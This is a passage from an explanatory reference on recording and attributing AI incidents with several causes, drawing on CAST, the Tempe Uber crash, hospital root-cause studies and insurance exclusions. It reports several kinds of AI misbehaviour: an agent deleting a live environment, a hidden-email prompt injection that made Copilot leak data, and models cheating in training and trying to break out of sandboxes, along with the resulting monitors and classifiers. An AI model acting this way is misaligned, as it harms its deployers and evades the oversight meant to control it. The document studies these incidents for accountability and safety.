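A higher score may still not mean a better attribution, because a failure can have more than one defensible answer. If one agent invents a fact and a second fails to check it, the correct answer under Who&When would be the first agent, because its mistake came earlier and correcting it would have saved the task. An engineer could reasonably blame the second, but a tool that gave that answer would score lower. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also scores answers against one agent and one step for each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution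 in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a more sensible approach, letting experts record more than one valid attribution for each of its 289 logs.

The larger limitation is that all these tools look for the cause only among the steps in the log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as predicting which step of the transcript failed. The Mythos 5 incident involved only one agent, so such a tool would always identify the right agent, and it might find the step where the model committed to publishing the package. But it could never attribute the incident to someone leaving the network open, because that happened before the first step.

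## How to record an incident with several causes

Accident investigators in aviation and other industries often trace decisions people made long before anything went wrong, and some of their methods are designed to avoid picking a single culprit. A record for AI incidents can borrow from these methods.

### Leveson's CAST method

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It treats an accident as a failure of control by the people and devices that should have kept a system safe. She sets out its nine steps in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

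The investigator starts by naming the hazard and mapping the chain of control. For a coding agent, the chain might run from the deployer's managers to an engineer, then to the agent, and then to a database. The map also shows what information flows back up the chain, such as alarms and logs.

The investigator then examines each controller in turn, starting with the one closest to the harm, and asks what they were supposed to do, what they did, what they believed, and why their actions seemed right at the time. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, applies this method to the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191. The crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky. It was too short for the aircraft, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died.

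| Controller | What they did | What they believed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 and took off | They were on runway 22 | It was dark, their chart was wrong because of construction, and the two runways looked alike |
| Tower controller | Cleared the take-off without checking where the aircraft was | The crew had reached runway 22 | Working alone at two jobs, short of sleep |
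| Comair | Left a local notice out of the crew's flight papers | The tower's recorded broadcast would cover local notices | In bankruptcy |
| Air traffic managers | Asked for two controllers on duty, but only verbally, and did not check | Their guidance was clear | Tight budget |

Finally, the investigator looks for what the structure as a whole lacked. At Lexington, nobody made sure that news of the construction reached the cockpit, and retraining the crew would not have fixed that. The airport relied on official notices to tell pilots that their charts were wrong, while Comair relied on the tower's broadcast, which left some notices out.

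Leveson asks what people believed because investigators who already know the outcome tend to judge them unfairly. One report on a chemical spill said the evidence "should have been sufficient" to show a control-room operator that a tank was filling. But the flow meter showed no flow, the control panel showed a closed valve, and an alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was broken. The report recommended reminding operators of their duty to respond to alarms, which would have left the faulty equipment in place.

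The slides give examples like these to support CAST, but no evidence that its users have fewer accidents. The method also works outside physical accidents. MIT (IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015) applies the same steps to a computer-security case at the retailer TJX.

A better-known alternative is the layered-defences or "Swiss cheese" model of the psychologist James Reason. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason traced many of the holes to earlier decisions by managers, so slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, are a little unfair to group his model with falling dominoes as a simple chain of events. But the picture of the slices makes it easy to assume that the layers fail independently. A map of who controls whom makes it easier to notice that one manager has weakened several layers, or that one layer depends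 on another, as Comair depended on the tower's broadcast.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the driving software and was running the test, so it was both developer and deployer. The Uber employee behind the wheel was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the impact.

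The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, states a "probable cause" but does not assign blame or legal liability. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her.

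The NTSB then listed what Uber contributed: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also named two other factors: Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation did not oversee testing sufficiently.

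Three accurate accounts of the death can point to three different causes. An account that quotes only the first sentence attributes the death to the operator. METRO Magazine's report on the board's meeting emphasised the safety culture, which points to the company. The headline of WLRN's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), based on documents from earlier that month, points to the software.

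The probable-cause statement omits the software's failure. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. The NTSB reasoned that a prototype can be expected to fail and that the danger therefore depended on the safeguards around it. This is the kind of judgement about what counts as normal that Halpern and Hitchcock describe. It is reasonable for a prototype, but a developer that warns customers about errors could use the same argument to keep its model off any list of causes.

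Uber had removed several of those safeguards. It had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the video of its operators. It also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Either Volvo's braking or an attentive operator could well have saved Herzberg's life. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of her movements with its braking switched on, and the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real figure might be lower. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

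Prosecutors charged only the operator. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. By November, when the NTSB adopted its report, another county's attorney had still not decided whether to charge the operator, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

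This doesn't show that the NTSB's first sentence led to the charge, since criminal law has its own tests and negligence is usually easier to prove against one person than against a company. By contrast, the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organizations rather than operators: the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle agencies, and Uber.

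### Evidence for incidents involving agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of investigation to AI agents. It divides the possible causes into three groups and specifies the information an investigator needs to check each one.

| Type of factor | What it covers | Most useful information |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, harness | System prompt, harness logs, technical documentation, a log of changes to the system |
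| Contextual | The task, the agent's tools, the information it receives | User's prompts, web pages or emails the agent read, each tool's permissions, state and errors |
| Cognitive | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The model's reasoning and actions also help with the first two groups. An investigator needs access to the same model version, with the same settings, to re-run the incident. "Cognitive" describes mistakes visible in the agent's behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

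EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows why the logs matter. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal a user's private data. Public information shows that Copilot's filters missed the attack, but not whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. The first might call for clearer labelling of each piece of text's source, and the second for different training. Ezell and colleagues would look for the answer in the model's written reasoning. That would help, but they acknowledge that such reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its output, and Anthropic had to withdraw a claim that relied on it.

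The framework has no clear place for the people supervising an agent. It cites an aviation scheme that has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational influences, but its own three groups leave these out. In the Kiro case, an investigator could record the broad permissions as a contextual factor, because "excessive tool access" is on the list, but would have nowhere to record the missing second approver.

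### A draft form from 2026

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) include organisational factors in their draft reporting form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. They also compared existing reporting schemes and found that these treat causes very differently. The European Commission's template has the question "What is the likely cause?", while the OECD's proposed framework has one about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor.

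In their own form, the reporter first describes what the system did, without explaining why. The reporter then lists each AI system involved as the "main contributing system" or an "other contributing system", with its version, intended and actual use, autonomy and tools. The section on causes has a free-text answer and a list of suspected factors, and the reporter can tick as many as apply. Some are technical, such as faults in the data, the model or the wider system. Others cover the system's deployment, its users' actions, the organisation around it, and weak rules or oversight. The reporter can also point to outside events or tick "unknown".

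People learn about an incident gradually, so reporters can send initial, follow-up and final versions of the form, and they mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown.

This is a clear improvement on forms that allow only one cause, but a reporter could tick "organisational context" for Kiro without saying which organisation or what it did, and reporters are not asked how strong the evidence is for each factor. Identifying a "main" system also means ranking the systems, possibly before anyone has investigated. The ranking covers only AI systems, so an agent could be the "main contributing system" in an incident mostly due to the permissions someone gave it.

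### One row per factor

The record proposed here gives each factor its own row and has no field for the main cause. It is this reference's own synthesis of these sources, and no regulator, database or company has tested it.

A factor gets a row if there is some evidence for it, if removing it might have prevented or reduced the harm, and if someone could have changed it. The entry states a fact, such as "no second approver", without judgements such as "careless deployer". The other columns record who controlled the factor at the time, what the evidence is and who supplied it, the result of any counterfactual test (a replay or simulation with that factor changed), and who could have prevented the problem and what that would have required. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry in any column.

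For the Kiro outage, the public evidence supports seven rows.

| Factor and layer | Who controlled it | Evidence | Counterfactual test | Who could have prevented it, and the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chose to delete the environment (model) | Unknown, but probably Anthropic | Unnamed sources in the Financial Times; Amazon neither confirmed nor denied it | None published | Developer, by retraining; cost unknown |
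| No hard stop before the deletion (harness) | Amazon's Kiro team | Follows from the deletion, if it happened | None published | Kiro team, with a one-off change; cost unknown |
| Role broader than expected (permissions) | AWS; the person is unknown | Amazon's own statement | None published | Whoever ran access control; probably cheap for one role |
| No second approver (safeguards) | AWS managers | Unnamed sources; Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards | None published | AWS managers, with one rule and some of a colleague's time per change |
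| Confirmation prompt off, or approved (safeguards) | Unknown; Kiro's designers or the engineer | Amazon's statement and its manual describe different defaults | None published | Depends on which happened |
| Request to the agent (user instruction) | AWS engineer | Wording unknown | None published | Unknown |
| Nobody watching the agent (supervision) | Engineer, under AWS's working practices | Unnamed sources | None published | Engineer, at the cost of much of the time the agent saved |

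Little of the evidence in the table is firm, and it can't settle the argument over Kiro. Amazon's statements directly support only the row on permissions, which is also the explanation least damaging to its product. An editor who ranked the causes by strength of evidence would agree with Amazon, mainly because Amazon chose what to disclose.

If Amazon kept the logs, it could run the tests in the missing-tests column. It could give Kiro the same request and role many times in a sealed copy of the environment, then repeat this with another model, with a hard stop, and with engineers working without an agent.

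### Objections to a longer record

Thorough investigations are slow and expensive. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and nobody will spend that long on every chatbot error, such as a misquoted refund policy. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises companies to prioritise which incidents and near misses to investigate. The Kiro table needed only news reports and manuals, so a short investigation is practical for many incidents, and investigators could reserve replays for severe or repeated ones. But they would have to preserve the evidence before knowing which incidents needed a replay. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic deleted most inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, and that some customers had agreements under which developers stored nothing.

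Companies will also want to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and keeping fuller ones for investigators, who could examine the system on the company's premises. The record can leave out most secrets, since it can give the result of a replay without publishing the prompt. Readers would then have to trust whoever ran the replay, which is a good reason to use an outside team. A company could also use "unknown" to avoid an awkward answer. Editors can make this harder by naming who could supply the missing fact, which for Kiro's confirmation prompt is Amazon.

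The risk of lawsuits is harder to deal with. The last column would give a plaintiff's lawyer much of what Learned Hand's negligence test requires, because it lists a precaution and its cost. US law bars the use of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident, but a company's own record of an AI incident has no comparable protection. Legislators could extend the rule to reports by an independent AI investigator. Victims would lose some useful evidence, though they could still gather the underlying facts. Without such a rule, companies will probably leave the last column blank, and outsiders will have to fill it in with rougher estimates.

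More columns also give coders more to disagree about. Sidhu and colleagues accept that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently, and they publish no figures on how often users of their form agree. Disagreement matters less when each factor has its own row, because two coders can disagree about whether the model contributed and still agree about the permissions. The record can also keep both answers with the evidence for each. Still, coders might disagree about which factors deserve a row, and the last column needs estimates that most coders aren't qualified to make. Before adopting this format, a database's maintainers should have several people code the same incidents separately, then drop any column on which they rarely agree.

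The most serious objection to naming everyone involved is that no one gets blamed. CAST's supporters would partly accept this, since the MIT OpenCourseWare slides call blame "the enemy of safety" and leave it to the courts. But Leveson also warns against responsibility that belongs to nobody in particular. At the plant with the chemical spill, any employee could order an evacuation, so everyone could assume someone else would. Leveson's remedy was to give one person the responsibility and authority to raise the alarm, with a backup if they failed to act.

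The same remedy works for the record if each row names a specific party and something that party could have done. "AWS managers could have required a second approval" is a more specific criticism than "user error", and AWS can respond to it. The rows also cover much of what Dennis Thompson wanted to know about each official, including what they had contributed and what they could have done. Answering CAST's question about what each person knew would require another column. The rows don't show how much fault each party bears, so a court or regulator would still have to apply its own standard. Choosing one main cause doesn't reliably assign blame correctly either. In Tempe, the operator got a criminal record, but Uber was never charged, even though it had removed the second operator and disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking during self-driving.

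## How the attributed cause decides which fixes are paid for

A company that blames an incident on "user error" will probably pay for training or approval steps, and one that blames the model will probably pay for retraining. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) described the general pattern in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, which compared eight manuals for accident investigators. They argued that the causes an investigation finds reflect the assumptions behind its method, and that each cause then typically becomes a specific problem to fix, which they called "what you find is what you fix".

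A manual describes how investigators should work. Hospitals are a better source of evidence about what gets fixed afterwards, because many of them must investigate serious incidents and write down their remedies.

### Training and reminders in hospitals

The usual method is root-cause analysis. A small team interviews the people involved, lists the factors that contributed, and recommends changes.

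Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, reviewed 302 root cause analyses from one large American teaching hospital, covering 2001 to 2008. Only 106 included any proposed fixes. The most common were training (20%), changes to procedures (just under 20%) and reminders about existing policy (15%). After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, investigators called the hospital's policy on counting sponges "effective as written despite this occurrence", named human error as a factor, and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. Surgical teams kept leaving objects inside patients during the eight years, although the hospital investigated each case.

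More recent investigations look similar. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, examined 300 investigations of very serious incidents in three Australian states. Of the contributing factors identified in the investigations, 47% concerned the people involved and 19% the organisation. The researchers also rated the recommendations on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Strong recommendations change equipment or software so that safety depends less on how people behave, medium ones change policies or working practices, and weak ones rely on training or sharing lessons. Only 6% were strong, 51% were medium and 43% were weak.

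Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 earlier studies with 4,579 recommendations between them. Under 7% of those that fitted the same scale were strong. (Kellogg's study was one of the 11, so the two results are not independent.)

These ratings are predictions, and nobody measured how well the fixes worked. Bowditch and colleagues attribute the weak recommendations to the focus on individuals, but they counted causes and recommendations separately and did not check whether the investigations that blamed people were also the ones that proposed training.

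The most direct link between the attributed cause and the chosen fix comes from *Our first review* (2020), in which Kwok and colleagues covered 214 incidents in Hong Kong public hospitals. They noticed that analyses naming staff behaviour as a root cause generally recommended discussing the incident at a meeting, re-educating the staff or holding a one-off training session. One analysis attributed a patient's wrong antibiotic dose to unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. It did not explain what had been unclear, and it recommended telling other staff about the incident.

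### Which recommendations get carried out

A recommendation still needs someone to act on it. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, followed up 55 investigations at a Swedish university hospital. Managers had acted on 45% of the recommendations they were asked about. Turnover contributed, since a new chief medical officer had looked at only 3 of the 29 investigations a predecessor had commissioned.

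A single department could carry out about 70% of the recommendations alone. Managers had acted on 47% of these and 42% of those that needed cooperation from elsewhere in the hospital, which gives little support to Wrigstad and colleagues' conclusion that closeness to the event helps a recommendation succeed. Investigators seem to have already narrowed the fixes, mostly to single departments, when they decided what to recommend. In 19 of 50 cases the hospital also made changes that no investigator had proposed, so the official cause was not all that prompted fixes.

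The same team then tested whether different investigators would find different causes. A patient recovering from heart-valve surgery had died after doctors, short of beds, moved the patient to another intensive care unit. The hospital, the health regulator and the national accident investigation authority each investigated. The hospital took four months and wrote 14 pages, while the accident authority took 33 months and wrote 81. According to *One event, three investigations* (2017), all three placed the causes close to the death in time and place. This is only one case, but it suggests that giving AI incidents to an outside investigator won't be enough if the investigator looks for causes in the same places as the company.

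### What AI companies fixed

AI companies' fixes have mostly matched the causes they named.

| Company and incident | Causes it named | Main fixes it announced |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Kiro outage | User error in access controls | Peer review and staff training |
| Amazon, shopping-site outage involving an AI tool | User error that its systems let spread | Updated internal guidance |
| Anthropic, by 31 August 2026 | Operational security and two faults in its models | Stronger sandboxes, new monitors, rules for testing partners, stricter review of training tasks |
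| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | Training, missing safeguards, slow response | Containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response |

Amazon's fixes after Kiro were stronger than the hospital studies would predict for "user error". One of Bowditch's examples of a strong recommendation is software that requires a senior doctor to authorise certain changes to a patient's record. Amazon's mandatory peer review would also count as strong if software blocks a change until a colleague approves it, but only as medium if it is a written rule. The staff training would count as weak.

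After the outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon also announced a 90-day "code safety reset". NDTV reports that the reset covered 335 critical systems and required engineers to document each change and get two reviews. Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers working with AI tools. A rule that covers changes in general fits both that denial and Amazon's view that AI was not the problem.

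Anthropic's case isn't a clean test of the hypothesis. The company first blamed operations and later also blamed faults in its models, but it announced nearly all its fixes together on 31 August, so they can't be sorted neatly by which diagnosis they followed.

The containment fixes do correspond to the first. Anthropic built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to have each model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and used the time to build a similar classifier for training, although the pause itself sounds like a response to a faulty model.

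Anthropic ran a new experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. None of the released models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. Anthropic also found that its own reviewers had dismissed some correctly flagged environments as false alarms, and it began tightening the rules for dismissing flags.

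OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* divides the company's plan into four parts that correspond closely to the causes it named. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and now requires monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. After the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

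Anthropic and OpenAI both blamed impossible tasks but chose different fixes. Anthropic asked its testing partners to screen out such tasks, while OpenAI concentrated on teaching models to stop.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's early steps as expensive and sincere, but objected that the company still treated the incident as a practical engineering problem, when he thinks the problem is deeper. If he is right, OpenAI has misdiagnosed the incident, even if it fixes everything on its list.

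### Pauses, people and money

Some measures that look like responses to the incidents began before the companies knew about the incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the transfer of 150 engineers to security work as one of the August changes. According to Anthropic's post, the transfer was part of a security effort that began in April, and most teams had met their targets by early summer.

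| Measure | Before or after the company discovered the incidents | Size disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid part of a training run after signs of cheating | Before, in February | Three days of training |
| Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Before, in April | About a month; it flagged over 10% of environments |
| Anthropic moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Before, from April | Roughly 150 people |
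| Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After | Length not given |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments | After | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After | Two weeks |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | After | Still on hold on 26 August |
| OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment | After | Number not given |

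OpenAI used its two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*. OpenAI says the work came "at significant cost" but gives no amount, and neither does Anthropic's post. Neither company says how much it spent on the model and how much on the safeguards around it. The lists of fixes are therefore a poor guide to priorities, because retraining described in one line may cost far more or far less than sandboxing described in ten.

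### Who can pay for which layer

A developer can't make a customer hire a second reviewer, and a deployer that blames the model can do little except complain or switch suppliers. So each has a practical reason to look for causes in the part of the system it controls, but also a financial reason to look elsewhere.

Advisers to deployers also recommend fixes that deployers can make themselves, whatever the cause. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reviewed Anthropic's July account and told companies not to rely too much on its distinction between operational failures and model failures. In either case, it said, companies should find out whether their logs would reveal an intrusion by an AI agent and whether their contracts require suppliers to tell them about one. This is sensible advice for a company that can't change the model.

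### Insurers and "arising out of"

Insurers influence which fixes their customers buy through the losses they agree to cover. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, if the harm arises out of generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any trained system that can create "content or responses", including code, so coding agents would qualify as well as chatbots.

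The words "arising out of" make the insurer's payment depend on an attribution. Suppose a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, the mixture gives off toxic gas that injures the customer, and an employee had forgotten to put warning labels on the bottles. The injury might not have happened if the chatbot had not given that advice, or if the bottles had been labelled. The insurer will say the injury arose out of AI, and the shop will say it arose out of an employee's mistake. American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal connection, which helps the insurer, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly, which helps the shop. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

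The exclusions also give deployers a new reason to attribute incidents to "user error", because a shop that publicly blames its chatbot may provide its insurer with an argument for refusing the claim.

Some insurers have gone further than Verisk. Jones Day (2026) describes a Berkley exclusion with the word "absolute" in its title. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*. But Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about coverage after a loss. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance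 Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers may be excluding AI because they can't yet price the risk. Erin Kenneally says in an interview with Hinton (2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. She has an interest in saying this because her company, DLTASKOP, wants to supply insurers with the evidence they need to price the risk, but the law firm Fenwick also finds exclusions more common than explicit cover.

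A few insurers sell AI policies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering one through Lloyd's of London. The Financial Times reported that the policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot that had been right 95% of the time fell to 85%. At least for that kind of failure, a tested baseline makes it much easier to decide whether the AI was at fault. The baseline would not help a company whose agent was as accurate as ever but had permission to delete the wrong database.

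The buyer of such a policy is often the deployer, so an insurer can ask it to add approval steps or restrict an agent's access, but not to retrain someone else's model. If insurers start giving discounts for good practice, most of the money for fixes will probably go into controls around the model, even where the model contributed more to the losses.

### When the fix comes first

People can also choose a cause because it suits a fix they already prefer. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel found signs of this in interviews with 22 Swedish accident investigators for *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010). Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", which were those with a practical remedy at the time. Better methods may not prevent this. Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson (2022), in *A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)*, note that everyday work pressures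 affect even advanced investigation methods.

In the AI cases, the attributed cause may have determined the fix, or the available fix may have influenced which cause was named. Amazon published its explanation of the Kiro outage and its fixes in the same statement, so outsiders can't tell which it settled on first. One of those fixes, peer review, also didn't imply a fault in Kiro, which Amazon sells. Anthropic had been removing flawed training environments for months before it named cheating in training as a likely contributor, so it already had a remedy for that cause. But it also tested the explanation with an experiment that could have produced evidence against it.

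Which layers a company controls could explain both the attribution and the fix. OpenAI and Anthropic train models, so they can find and repair faults in training. AWS's engineers were using a tool that probably ran on another company's model, so changing permissions was much easier for them than changing the model. The comparison therefore supports the claim that fixes usually go to the layers a company has blamed, but it can't show that blaming a different layer would have changed the spending. The cases are also few and famous, and the companies were under pressure to announce a fix for every cause they admitted.

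A simple experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could give teams of engineers the same incident file and budget, tell some that the official cause was user error and others that it was the model, and compare which fixes they pay for. If the teams chose mostly the same fixes, the attributed cause would matter less than Lundberg and colleagues supposed.

### The case for each kind of fix

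Deployer fixes are usually fast, cheap and specific. A company can narrow an agent's permissions the same day, without waiting months for a new model. The change works however the model behaves, and it also protects against careless employees. Even OpenAI got its largest measured improvement from changing its product's instructions and surrounding software, not from retraining the model.

The hospital studies support some of these fixes more than others. Kellogg and colleagues cite a common ranking in safety engineering, in which removing a hazard works best, followed by physically guarding against it and then warning people about it. Taking away an agent's ability to delete live data removes the hazard, while telling engineers to watch the agent more carefully is only a warning, though it is the most natural response to a finding of "user error".

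By the same ranking, retraining a model may not be a strong fix, because it makes a harmful action less likely but leaves it possible, much like training a member of staff. Models do have advantages over staff, though, because a developer can test the retrained model on thousands of simulated tasks, and every copy has had the same training.

The main argument for fixing the model is that the fix reaches every customer, including those who would never have added a safeguard. In the earlier example of 400 companies that each had a 2% yearly chance of losing a database, about eight would lose one each year. If the developer only advised them to add approval steps, and they followed that advice as often as the Swedish managers acted on recommendations, there would be 4.4 losses a year. Retraining that stopped 60% of deletions would leave 3.2.

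Retraining also has a downside for every customer, because a model trained to accept failure may give up on tasks it could have finished. Anthropic left such training out of Mythos 5 partly because of this worry. Combining retraining with approval steps would cut the losses to about 1.8 a year. But the developer would have to pay for the retraining and its customers for the approval steps, and a postmortem that names a single cause gives only one of them a reason to pay.
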